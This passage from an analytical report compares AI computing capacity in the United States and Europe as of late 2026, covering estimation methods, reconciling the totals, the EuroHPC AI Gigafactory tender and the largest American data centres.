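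By this method, the United States has 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 and China has about 10%, according to an October 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The summary has no figure for Europe, which shares the remaining 18% or so with all other countries, including Japan, India and the Gulf states.

America's share of newly added compute has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch AI's results, puts it at 60 to 63% a year between 2022 and 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. 何 also reports the 78%. America's share of the total stock in mid-2026 was also 72%, but that includes the additions from the first half of 2026, so the share at the end of 2025 must have been lower. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so about 38% of it was then less than six months old. Removing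 that newer part, 78% of which was American, leaves an American share of about 68% at the end of 2025.

Customs codes are an imprecise way to count AI chips because governments designed them long before AI chips existed. The Federal Reserve uses three codes that cover servers, graphics processors and related parts, but these also include ordinary computer equipment and miss some AI hardware. Two countries may also classify the same shipment differently. In July 2025 the United States recorded more than twice as many imports from Taiwan under one of these codes as Taiwan recorded exports to the United States, but the totals for all three codes differed by only about 3%. An estimate based on a single code could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

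Chips do not always stay in the first country that imports them. Mexican factories import components and send equipment on to the United States, so adding up all imports would count some hardware twice. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled into China through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is more than five times the capacity that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele found in Europe.

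The Federal Reserve's trade figures allow a rough check on Europe's position. In the twelve months to July 2025, American imports under the three codes were worth 4.6 times as much as the EU's. But in 2022, before the AI boom, the United States was already importing 2.8 times as much as the EU, and most of that was ordinary equipment. The rise since 2022 is therefore a better indicator of AI hardware, and it was about nine times as large in the United States as in the EU. This calculation assumes that trade in ordinary equipment stayed constant, and it measures dollars instead of computing speed. However, it does not depend on anyone disclosing a data centre, and its result is close to the ratios from the cluster lists.

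### The power capacity of known data centres

Europe 2031 bases its count on the power capacity of data centres. It uses company press releases, trade publications, local newspapers and Epoch AI's cluster list to build a database of existing and announced AI data centres in Europe with at least 10 megawatts (MW) of capacity. Developers often publish a site's power supply long before they say which chips it will contain, so this method finds sites that a chip count would miss. The database shows European capacity reaching around 2 gigawatts (GW) by the end of 2026.

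Europe 2031 assumes that Europe now has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which it describes as a decline from the 6 to 7% it takes from Pilz and colleagues for early 2025. The 5% is therefore adjusted from the cluster list and only partly based on the new database. Semafor's *Europe at risk of AI-driven irrelevance*, a June 2026 news report, quotes the group behind Europe 2031 as putting the United States at 80%, or 16 times Europe's share.

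The database may imply a smaller European share. Europe 2031 puts the capacity of the world's AI data centres at about 30 GW at the beginning of 2026, growing around 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the world would have about 66 GW by the end of the year, and the 2 GW that the database counts in Europe would be 3% of it. Either the database misses about two fifths of Europe's capacity, or Europe's share has fallen below 5%.

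The totals will be too high if developers never build some of the sites they have announced, while plans that are still secret make them too low. The database also leaves out general-purpose data centres not labelled as AI sites, although some of them contain AI chips. Europe 2031 expects the omitted share to be small but gives no estimate.

Power figures also provide a check on RAND's total of 123,000 H100e in Europe. If these were all H100s, they would need about 178 MW, at 1.45 kilowatts each. If Europe had 5% of 30 GW, that would be 1.5 GW, more than eight times as much. Even if European capacity tripled during 2026 to reach the 2 GW in the database, it would have started the year at about 670 MW, nearly four times what the RAND total requires.

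### Reconciling the totals

The counts disagree mainly because cluster lists include only publicly described sites. Multiplying global chip sales by each region's share gives an estimate that includes undisclosed sites. The totals below come from this calculation, and no organisation has published them.

The world total at the end of 2025 was probably between 15 and 20 million H100e. The Decoder reported Epoch AI's figure of more than 15 million in early January 2026, before Nvidia had closed the quarter that includes December, so the figure probably leaves out the last months of 2025. With quarterly sales growing about 2.5-fold a year, one more quarter would add about 4 million H100e, for a total of about 19 million.

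A 72% share of 15 to 20 million H100e puts about 11 to 14 million in the United States, eight to ten times RAND's US figure. The American share was probably 68% at the end of 2025, which would lower that total by up to 800,000. A 5% share puts 750,000 to 1 million H100e in Europe, six to eight times RAND's European figure.

These multiples are what one would expect if the RAND counts came from a list of clusters. The RAND total would then cover 10 to 13% of the American stock and 12 to 16% of the European one, close to the 10 to 20% that Epoch AI estimates its own list covers. The large and small totals are thus compatible, because the small ones include only the clusters that analysts can name, while the large ones also include chips in unknown locations.

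### American cloud companies' chips in Europe

Much of the uncertainty about Europe comes from the hyperscalers, which run data centres in many European countries but do not publish how many AI chips each one contains. They have about 11 to 14 million H100e worldwide, so each 1% of their chips is between 107,000 and 142,000 H100e, roughly as much as the RAND total for all of Europe. If the hyperscalers kept 5% of their chips in Europe, they would have more than 500,000 H100e there, most of it missing from the cluster lists.

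A larger hidden stock would narrow the gap but not close it. If the hyperscalers kept 10% of their chips in Europe, and everyone else's chips there made up another 2% of the world total, Europe would have about 9% of the world's capacity and the United States 72%, a ratio of eight to one. The additional chips would belong to American companies, which could use them for customers on other continents.

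Cloud companies have reason to place inference chips near their customers, so Europe very likely has some unannounced capacity. But the customs data limit how much there can be. Chips that arrive from Taiwan have to pass through European customs whether or not their owner announces the site, and all countries other than the United States and China together account for only 18%.

### From sale to operation

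Counts based on sales and customs data include chips that are not yet running. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach the data centre, and Epoch AI says installing them and bringing them into operation can take further weeks or months. Chips still in Nvidia's own warehouses do not count as sold.

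The delay has a large effect because the stock is growing quickly. At 2.6-fold growth a year, a three-month delay leaves about 21% of the chips not yet running, and a six-month delay leaves 38%. Of 19 million H100e sold, about 15 million would be running after a three-month delay and 12 million after six months. Epoch AI separately estimated that 12 to 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

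The delay between buying a chip and running it may well be longer in Europe, where new sites often wait for a grid connection. An equal delay would leave the ratio unchanged, but if American owners needed three months and European owners six, a ratio of 14:1 in chips sold would become about 18:1 in chips running. Fast growth also makes old totals misleading. A count from March 2025 is less than half as large as one made by the same method in January 2026, so comparing an early figure for one region with a later one for the other can double or halve the apparent gap.

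### What the ratios have in common

The table sets out the main estimates. Two rows combine an American share from one source with the European share from another.

| Estimate | Date | United States | Europe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | Start of 2026 | 1.4 million H100e | 123,000 H100e | 11:1 |
| Customs share, with Europe 2031 for Europe | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 5% | 14:1 |
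| Epoch AI's earlier estimate, reported by 何, with Europe 2031 for Europe | End of 2025 | 75% | 5% | 15:1 |
| Europe 2031's authors, quoted by Semafor | June 2026 | 80% | 5% | 16:1 |
| Epoch AI's cluster list, added up by the Federal Reserve | July 2025 | 1.42 million H100e | 85,000 H100e (EU only) | 17:1 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the five rows use the same 5% for Europe, which comes partly from the cluster list, and the RAND figures may also come from that list. Only the comparison of trade figures, which gives about 9:1 for the EU, is independent of the list. The customs data show that the American lead is at least four to one, which is what it would be if Europe had all of the 18% outside the United States and China. Europe's real share must be well below 18% because other countries have bought many chips.

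The United States almost certainly has several times Europe's capacity, and probably about ten times or more. Its lead has grown since 2023. None of the methods is precise enough to distinguish 11:1 from 17:1, or to tell whether Europe's share rose or fell by a percentage point in a given year.

Claims about absolute size depend much more on the counting method. The roughly 250,000 H100e that probably trained GPT-6 Astra exceed the entire European stock in the RAND count but are only a quarter to a third of the stock estimated from chip sales. By the larger estimate, Europe already has enough chips for a training run of that size, but many of them are probably in cloud data centres that serve customers every day, and no single European developer could rent them all at once. The smaller count of known clusters is therefore closer to what a developer could use to train a frontier model, although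 it omits any large cluster that its owner has kept secret.

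## What Europe is running and building

Europe's most powerful public machine for AI is JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) put at about 24,000 H100e. That is about a fifth of the 123,000 H100e RAND counted across the continent. Private companies plan most of the capacity due by 2031, and ten projects account for more than half of it.

### Public supercomputers

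JUPITER is one of the supercomputers of the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which the EU and participating countries pool money for such machines. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on them, so a single user seldom gets a whole machine. A developer that had all of JUPITER for 100 days at 30% utilisation could do a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a quarter of the compute used to train Grok 4 and about a tenth of what GPT-6 Astra probably took.

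JUPITER ranked fifth in the Top500 in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The other EuroHPC machines are smaller. LUMI, in Finland, has about 2,300 H100e at 8-bit. LISA, an upgrade to Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, entered the ranking for the first time. Alice Recoque, a French machine in the same class as JUPITER, will not arrive until 2027, although EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) already includes it among 12 deployed EuroHPC supercomputers.

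EuroHPC is also setting up 19 AI Factories, which give start-ups and small companies free support and access to its supercomputers, and 13 smaller "antennas". Adding the AI Factories to the list of supercomputers would count some chips twice, including those in JUPITER, the most powerful AI Factory.

### Private sites in operation

Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich, one of the few private sites with a published chip count, opened in February 2026 with 10,000 Nvidia chips. It was fully booked within seven months, according to *Deutsche Telekom Aktie steigt gegen den Chip-Sturm*, an article on the investor website AktienCheck. Siemens, Daimler Truck and several robotics companies use it for simulations and for training and running models. In November Deutsche Telekom said it would spend almost €250 million to expand the site to about 20,000 chips and 20 MW.

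The figures of 20,000 chips and 20 MW do not fit together well. The chips belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and the new ones are B300s. Under Epoch AI's formula, 20,000 chips would need about 44 MW if each drew 1,000 watts and the site's overhead was 1.2. Either many of the chips are smaller models or the 20 MW covers only part of the equipment. The expanded site could therefore have from about 21,000 H100e, if power is the limit, to 46,000, if all the chips are as fast as a B300.

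Deutsche Telekom says the opening alone raised Germany's AI computing capacity by 50%. The original 10,000 chips equal at most about 23,000 H100e, which would mean Germany had at most about 45,000 H100e beforehand, over half of it in JUPITER. The company's figure probably leaves out undisclosed chips that American cloud companies run in Germany.

Most of Europe's AI computing capacity is now in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031. AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026), which uses the same data, shows that Norway has the most. Europe 2031 projects 2 GW across the continent by the end of 2026, or about 1.4 million H100e if the chips are all H100s and 2 million if they are all GB200s.

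The hyperscalers' ordinary cloud regions are the hardest part to describe, because the companies announce spending instead of chip counts. In November 2025 Google said it would invest €5.5 billion in Germany through 2029, including a new data centre near Frankfurt, according to S&P Global (2025). The plan covers digital infrastructure in general, and Google has not said how much of the money will go to AI chips.

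### The AI Gigafactory call

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia of companies, investors and public bodies to bid for contracts to build up to seven AI Gigafactories. The tender documents set the size of each site in H100e, whereas the earlier pledges were for 100,000 chips. The documents also divide the sites into two groups, called lots, with a lower minimum size for the smaller sites.

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
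|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| Minimum power in phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money per site, phase 1 | up to €100 million | up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 30 December 2026 |

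If EuroHPC fills all seven places, the minimum sizes add up to 220,000 H100e in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. At those sizes, the phase 1 sites together would have less capacity than the roughly 250,000 H100e that probably trained GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

The winners may build more than the minimum. EuroHPC sets no upper limit, and the power it requires would allow larger sites. With GB200s, 120 MW could support about 120,000 H100e and 150 MW about 150,000, 50 to 60% above the minimums. Seven sites that used all their required power this way would have about 940,000 H100e, and newer chips would raise the total.

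A Gigafactory may consist of several linked sites, even in different countries, but one of them must have at least 75,000 H100e. A consortium therefore can't qualify by combining only small data centres.

Private consortia, each led by a company or public body under EU control, will own the Gigafactories. American cloud companies may still take part and rent capacity as major customers. The EU and national governments will buy a share of the computing time for researchers, small companies and public administrations. In phase 1, half of that time in Lot 1 and 40% in Lot 2 will go to ready-made services, such as access to models that the operator hosts. For very heavy work, such as training a large model, operators have to offer public users a single undivided block of chips only "on a best-efforts basis", so a European developer could not count on having a whole Gigafactory for several months.

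### How much of the money is firm

The public contribution is up to €10 billion, split equally between the EU and member states. The European Commission expects this to attract at least €20 billion of private investment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The total of €30 billion is consistent with EuroHPC's estimate that each site will cost at least €4 to 5 billion, or €28 to 35 billion for seven sites.

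Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion is available now. It comes from the current EU budget, which ends in 2027, and pays for phase 1. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the member states and the European Parliament have not yet agreed. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, so the firm public money for phase 1 should come to about €2 billion, a fifth of the advertised total.

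Even that is not yet under contract, because EuroHPC will sign only after it has chosen the winners. Some governments have also not finished committing their share. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the later deadline in Lot 1 to member states needing more time to complete their budget procedures.

Public bodies will pay for computing time over five years, starting when a site is ready for use, but not for construction, so the consortium has to raise the money for the building, the chips and the electricity itself. A long-term public customer should make lenders more willing to lend, but the contract guarantees only phase 1.

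EuroHPC also limits the EU's contribution to 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €200 million in phase 1 of Lot 2, a consortium would have to spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment. Deutsche Telekom is paying about €25,000 per chip for its expansion in Munich, and at that price the consortium would get about 47,000 chips. If they were B300s, that would be over 100,000 H100e, more than twice the phase 1 minimum. The comparison is rough, because Deutsche Telekom already had the building and its mix of chips is uncertain. But it suggests that a consortium building only the minimum would receive well under the full €200 million.

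### What bidders submitted

EuroHPC set the deadline at 12 November 2026 but moved it before anyone had to bid. Both new deadlines have not passed as of early December, so no final list of bids exists.

On 22 October Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels had extended the call to 3 December after receiving no bids. The original deadline was still three weeks away, and few consortia would have finished a bid worth billions by then, so the absence of bids is only weak evidence of a lack of interest. On 5 November EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to February and said that, for technical reasons, it would disregard every draft and completed bid already in its system, so any consortium that had submitted early has to do so again. On 25 November it postponed the Lot 2 deadline again, to 30 December. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la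 convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the extension was to give bidders more time to prepare.

Interest was much broader at the start. An informal call in 2025 drew 77 proposals for 60 sites in 16 member states, according to the European Commission, or 76 according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Consultations*. Proposals at that stage committed nobody to anything. By November 2026 the press was naming far fewer consortia:

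- **Spain.** The national and Catalan governments, Telefónica, the bank Santander, the construction group ACS and the software company Multiverse Computing are preparing a Lot 2 bid. They plan to start with 54 MW at Móra la Nova in Catalonia, with an option to expand to 179 MW.
- **France.** The telecoms company Orange and Scaleway, the cloud business of the Iliad group, belong to a consortium called AION. Its eventual goal is 200 MW and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s.
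- **The Nordic and Baltic countries.** Nokia, Telia, Nscale, the Finnish cloud company Verda and the Estonian company Skeleton Technologies have formed AIGF Northern. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists its sites as Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn region, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish location that it has yet to choose.
- **Portugal.** The state development bank is preparing a Lot 2 bid, and the government is negotiating with Spain about a joint one.
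- **Czechia.** České Radiokomunikace, a company that wants to build a Gigafactory near Prague, already has a data centre under construction there. It will open the site even if its bid fails, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*.

Germany's position is less clear. Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos have left the consortium that the construction company Hochtief was assembling, according to unnamed insiders quoted in the newspaper Handelsblatt and cited in Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*. Deutsche Telekom was due to decide in December whether to take part. Bernhard's *Ausverkauft* reports that Deutsche Telekom's chief executive thinks the tender's terms would leave too much capacity unused. Other potential bidders also worry about demand, and the think tank interface points out that Europe has only one leading AI developer, the French company Mistral.

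The Commission still expects construction to begin in 2027. EuroHPC allows the winners up to 18 months from signature to open phase 1, so a site whose contract is signed in mid-2027 might not open until the end of 2028. Consortia then have up to a year to complete phase 2 once the money is available, which cannot be before the next EU budget begins in 2028. The full 600,000 H100e is therefore unlikely to be running before 2029, even if EU governments agree the budget on time.

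### The largest private plans

Europe 2031 projects that European AI capacity will grow from about 2 GW at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW by 2031. The European Data Centre Association put the IT power capacity of all Europe's data centres at 14.8 GW in 2025, according to Enlit's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. Developers would have to add more capacity for AI alone in five years than all of Europe's data centres had in 2025.

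France would have 37% of the 2031 total, or about 7.8 GW, and Norway and Germany would have 9%, or about 1.9 GW, each. Norway's share would fall as France overtakes it, but Norway's 2031 capacity would be almost as large as all of Europe's at the end of 2026. Developers plan the biggest projects, campuses of a gigawatt or more, in France and Portugal. Europe 2031 also lists sites of more than 500 MW in the Netherlands, Romania, Norway, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom.

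The largest French projects include a data centre planned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank and a campus for Mistral. Portugal's largest is Start Campus at Sines, on the Atlantic coast, which has a planned size of up to 1.2 GW, according to the bank MUFG (2026). If filled with GB200s, it would have about 1.2 million H100e, ten times the RAND count for all of Europe. The American company Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it would invest $10 billion in AI computing capacity in Portugal with Start Campus, Nvidia and Nscale, and it would control who uses the chips.

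The announcement is the easiest stage of projects like these. Before construction can begin in earnest, a developer needs permits, a grid connection and enough money to buy the chips. The table shows how far some of the projects had come by early December 2026.

| Project | Planned size | What is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom, Munich | 20 MW | Phase one running, expansion funded by the company |
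| České Radiokomunikace, near Prague | part of a Gigafactory bid | Data centre under construction, EU money not awarded |
| Start Campus, Sines | up to 1.2 GW | $10 billion announced by Microsoft for capacity in Portugal |
| Portuguese Gigafactory | grid connection of up to 260 MVA | Connection guaranteed if the bid wins |
| Spanish Gigafactory | 54 MW, then up to 179 MW | Partners agreed, bid in preparation |
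| AION, France | 200 MW | Partners agreed, bid in preparation |
| AIGF Northern | four sites | Partners agreed, Swedish site not chosen |

On 26 November the Portuguese government declared the national bid a project of strategic interest, which guarantees it a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). That is well above the 150 MW that Lot 2 requires. But the guarantee takes effect only if EuroHPC selects the project, and most of the project's public money still depends on the next EU budget.

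### How much depends on a few projects

Europe 2031 assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced, so its 21 GW total combines sites already under construction with sites that have only been announced.

AI World counts 101 known projects, and the ten largest account for more than half of the planned capacity. The ten therefore average over 1 GW each, while the other 91 average less than 115 MW. If the ten largest deliver only half of their planned capacity by 2031, Europe will have at most about 16 GW, even if every smaller project is finished on time. If none of the ten is built, the other 91 will provide less than 10.5 GW.

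Revisions to Europe 2031 show the same dependence. An earlier draft put European capacity in 2031 at just over 17 GW, with 24% of it in France. The published version raised the total to almost 21 GW and France's share to 37%. France's forecast capacity therefore rose from about 4 GW to nearly 8 GW, while the rest of Europe stayed at about 13 GW. A few French announcements raised the forecast for the whole continent by about a fifth. The same revision lowered the estimate for the end of 2026 from 2.3 GW to 2 GW.

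AI World gives a much lower figure for France, 2.4 GW by 2031, or 35.3% of the European total. That implies a total of only 6.8 GW. The percentage is close to Europe 2031's but the gigawatt figure is not, so the 2.4 GW is probably an error or covers only some of the projects.

At the minimum power that EuroHPC requires, seven Gigafactories would need 930 MW, less than 5% of the 21 GW total. Some may already be in the database under other names. AI World gives the example of the planned Volt data centre in the Netherlands, which could become a Gigafactory and be counted twice. That looks unlikely for now, because the Netherlands is not among the 18 countries that the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform lists as having signed the joint purchasing agreement. The French, Spanish and Portuguese bids could still be counted twice, since all three countries have signed.

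## What the United States is running and building

At the end of November 2026 the largest American site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.475 million H100e, twelve times as many as RAND counted in all of Europe at the start of the year. Four other American campuses had between 769,000 and just over a million each, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The IT power in the table is the electrical capacity available to chips, servers and network equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to that.

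| Site | H100e | IT power | Owner of the chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | Anthropic, Cursor, SpaceXAI |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | 636 MW | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft |

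Together these sites have 4.85 million H100e. At the end of 2025 they had about 1.46 million, which was slightly more than RAND's count for the entire United States.

### The largest running sites

SpaceXAI, which combines Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI, began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025. The site had 110,000 GB200s running by October and 1.1 million H100e by June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). To get electricity quickly, the company installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi. A developer with the whole site to itself for 100 days, at 30% utilisation, could do a training run of about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly six times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. In practice, SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and with Cursor, which makes AI coding software.

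New Carlisle is the main site of Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to supply Anthropic with Amazon's Trainium chips. The project spans three states and had a million Trainium 2 chips by October 2025 (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*), or roughly 600,000 H100e. Amazon's site in Canton, Mississippi, with 214,000 H100e, is probably also part of the project, according to Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* (2026). Anthropic also rents all of Colossus 1, which makes it the only listed user of about 1.1 million H100e across that site and New Carlisle.

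Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. It has more computing capacity than New Carlisle while using less power because Oracle fills it with Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Google is missing from the table partly because of how Epoch AI defines a site. Epoch generally groups buildings less than 10 km apart into one site, while Google spreads its capacity over several campuses in the same region. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* ranks Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus first and second, but those totals include ordinary cloud computing. Analysts at SemiAnalysis think only about half of the gigawatt or more around Columbus serves AI.

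### How Epoch AI measures a site from outside

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power a site can support. Analysts count the units and their fans, estimate the capacity of each from manufacturers' specifications, and calculate:

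IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google data centre in Omaha, this model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly the value in a permit document. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because the analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

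Permits and company statements provide further checks. Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Abilene, with figures from 139 to 190 MW including cooling, and it settled on 147 MW. If it knows which chips a site contains, it calculates IT power from them, which is more reliable. Otherwise it infers the chips from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

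Amazon's standard buildings have no visible cooling equipment, so at New Carlisle Epoch AI relies mainly on the rule that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. At Prometheus, where Meta has put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, Epoch AI used infrared drone video. On 31 August, four tents in a group of six had warm roof vents, and about 69% of the neighbouring gas power plant's capacity was running.

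Some of the "current" figures are earlier forecasts for dates that have now passed. The August video supports 536,000 H100e and 471 MW at Prometheus. The table's figure of 770,000 H100e assumes that two on-site power plants were fully working by 30 November, as company and permit documents had indicated, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* (2026). Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and its opening dates to be within six months, 80% of the time.

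In September 2026 the database covered 86 sites worldwide with about 44% of global AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December it covered 46%, with a range of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters covers only 10 to 20%, mainly because chip orders are easier to hide than large buildings. Most of the sites in the database are American, although Epoch AI accepts smaller ones abroad to make the coverage more balanced.

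### Records and plans to 2028

Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power* found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at a single site had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024 (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), doubling every ten months. The record rose from 237 MW at Google's campus in Papillion, Nebraska, in August 2024 to 946 MW at Colossus 2 in June 2026. The record for computing capacity doubles every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute*. It grows faster than power because each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

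The power trend comes from only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by surpassing its own earlier record. Epoch AI also compared the trend with sites now under construction. Those due by early 2027 roughly fit it, but the three sites expected to set records in 2028 would have only about half the power it predicts. Epoch AI considers this at most weak evidence of a slowdown, because the sample is small and its estimates of power and opening dates are uncertain.

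The largest planned campuses, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed them in November, are:

| Site | Owner | Planned IT power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
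| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

These five would have 9.1 GW, more than four times what Europe 2031 projects for all of Europe at the end of 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100e in January 2028. It expects New Carlisle to have 1.75 million in March 2028, because Amazon will probably fill the new buildings with its own Trainium 3 chips.

Stargate has seven American sites. In April, only 0.3 GW was running, all of it in Abilene, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected that the sites would together exceed 9 GW by 2029.

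### What the companies are spending

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle plan to invest a combined total of more than $600 billion in 2026. Part of that goes to ordinary cloud computing and to data centres in other countries. In June, Epoch AI found that their combined capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which they would need to borrow or draw on reserves to keep spending at that pace.

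A second measure counts investment by all companies, but only in the United States. Spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% earlier. In an economy of about $31 trillion, that is roughly $430 billion a year.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Much of this is rent paid to cloud companies, so adding it to those companies' own investment would count some of the same chips twice.

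Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and electrical works. The five largest running sites added about 2.9 GW between the end of 2025 and the end of November 2026, which at that price cost about $112 billion. New Carlisle alone has cost $39.3 billion so far, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), about as much as the EU expects to raise for all seven Gigafactories.

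### The largest American and European sites compared

Europe's largest running AI site is probably Google's campus at Waltham Cross, north of London, which Epoch AI has listed at 88 MW of IT power since September 2025. Google's American sites of about that size and age have 600 to 700 H100e per megawatt, so Waltham Cross probably has between 50,000 and 60,000 H100e. Colossus 2 has fourteen times as much power as Waltham Cross and about 25 times as much computing capacity. Its computing capacity is about 60 times JUPITER's.

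The Start Campus site at Sines is further along than its announcements suggest. Its first building has been running 12,600 Nvidia chips for Microsoft since spring 2026, or about 32,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026). Nscale, which owns the chips, plans to install more than 66,000 of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips for Microsoft. Epoch AI expects a second building to bring Sines to 472,000 H100e in September 2027. That would be about a third of Colossus 2's current capacity, but almost five times the minimum size of the larger type of Gigafactory.

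In *Compute für alle*, an essay on European AI policy, Grimm calls the planned Gigafactories 50 times smaller than sites planned abroad. At the tender's minimum sizes, that is true only in the most extreme comparison, between Hyperion's 3.7 million H100e and a Gigafactory with 75,000. A Gigafactory of the minimum size would be 15 to 20 times smaller than Colossus 2 is now. All seven together, at 600,000 H100e, would have about 40% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

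EuroHPC allows 18 months for a first phase that may be as small as 25,000 H100e. By comparison, Colossus 2 went from land clearing to 1.1 million H100e in less than 16 months, although it had the advantage of an existing building.

### American plans that slipped

American sites also open later than projected. The table compares the opening dates that Epoch AI projected in June 2026 with its most recent estimates. Both sets of dates are Epoch AI's own, so some changes correct its earlier judgement rather than reflect construction delays.

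| Site | Milestone | Projected in June 2026 | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| Abilene | 1.0 million H100e | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 H100e | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million H100e | October 2026 | July 2027 |
| Amazon, Mississippi | 510,000 H100e | September 2026 | early 2028 |

Prometheus is the clearest case. In June, Epoch AI estimated that the site had 680,000 H100e in mid-May, but it later cut that estimate to 419,000. Grimm had expected Prometheus to reach 1,275 MW by October, a figure that may have included cooling. The November estimate was 676 MW of IT power, or only about 950 MW with a generous allowance for cooling. Twelve tents that looked finished in August were still waiting for their power plants, and Epoch AI does not expect the last six to open before the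 third quarter of 2028.

Abilene has kept close to its original plan. While most of the site was still under construction, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that it would be finished in 2026 and need 1.2 GW. Its eight buildings, at 147 MW each, total 1.18 GW. The article also reported that the Stargate joint venture had not yet signed any contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank.

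Abilene will not grow further under Stargate. *Stargate Abilene*, from the news site gentic.news, reports that the project was capped at 1.2 GW in March 2026. Epoch AI lists Microsoft as the owner and user of the next expansion, due in late 2027 with 1.5 million H100e. OpenAI therefore lost a possible extension, but the capacity stays in the United States. Microsoft paused the second phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in January 2025, but that campus is now the largest planned site in the country.

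A site's projected compute can also fall without any physical change there. On 30 October Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 million H100e to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. It now expects Nvidia's B300s to fill part of the site, which it had previously expected to hold only newer Rubin chips.

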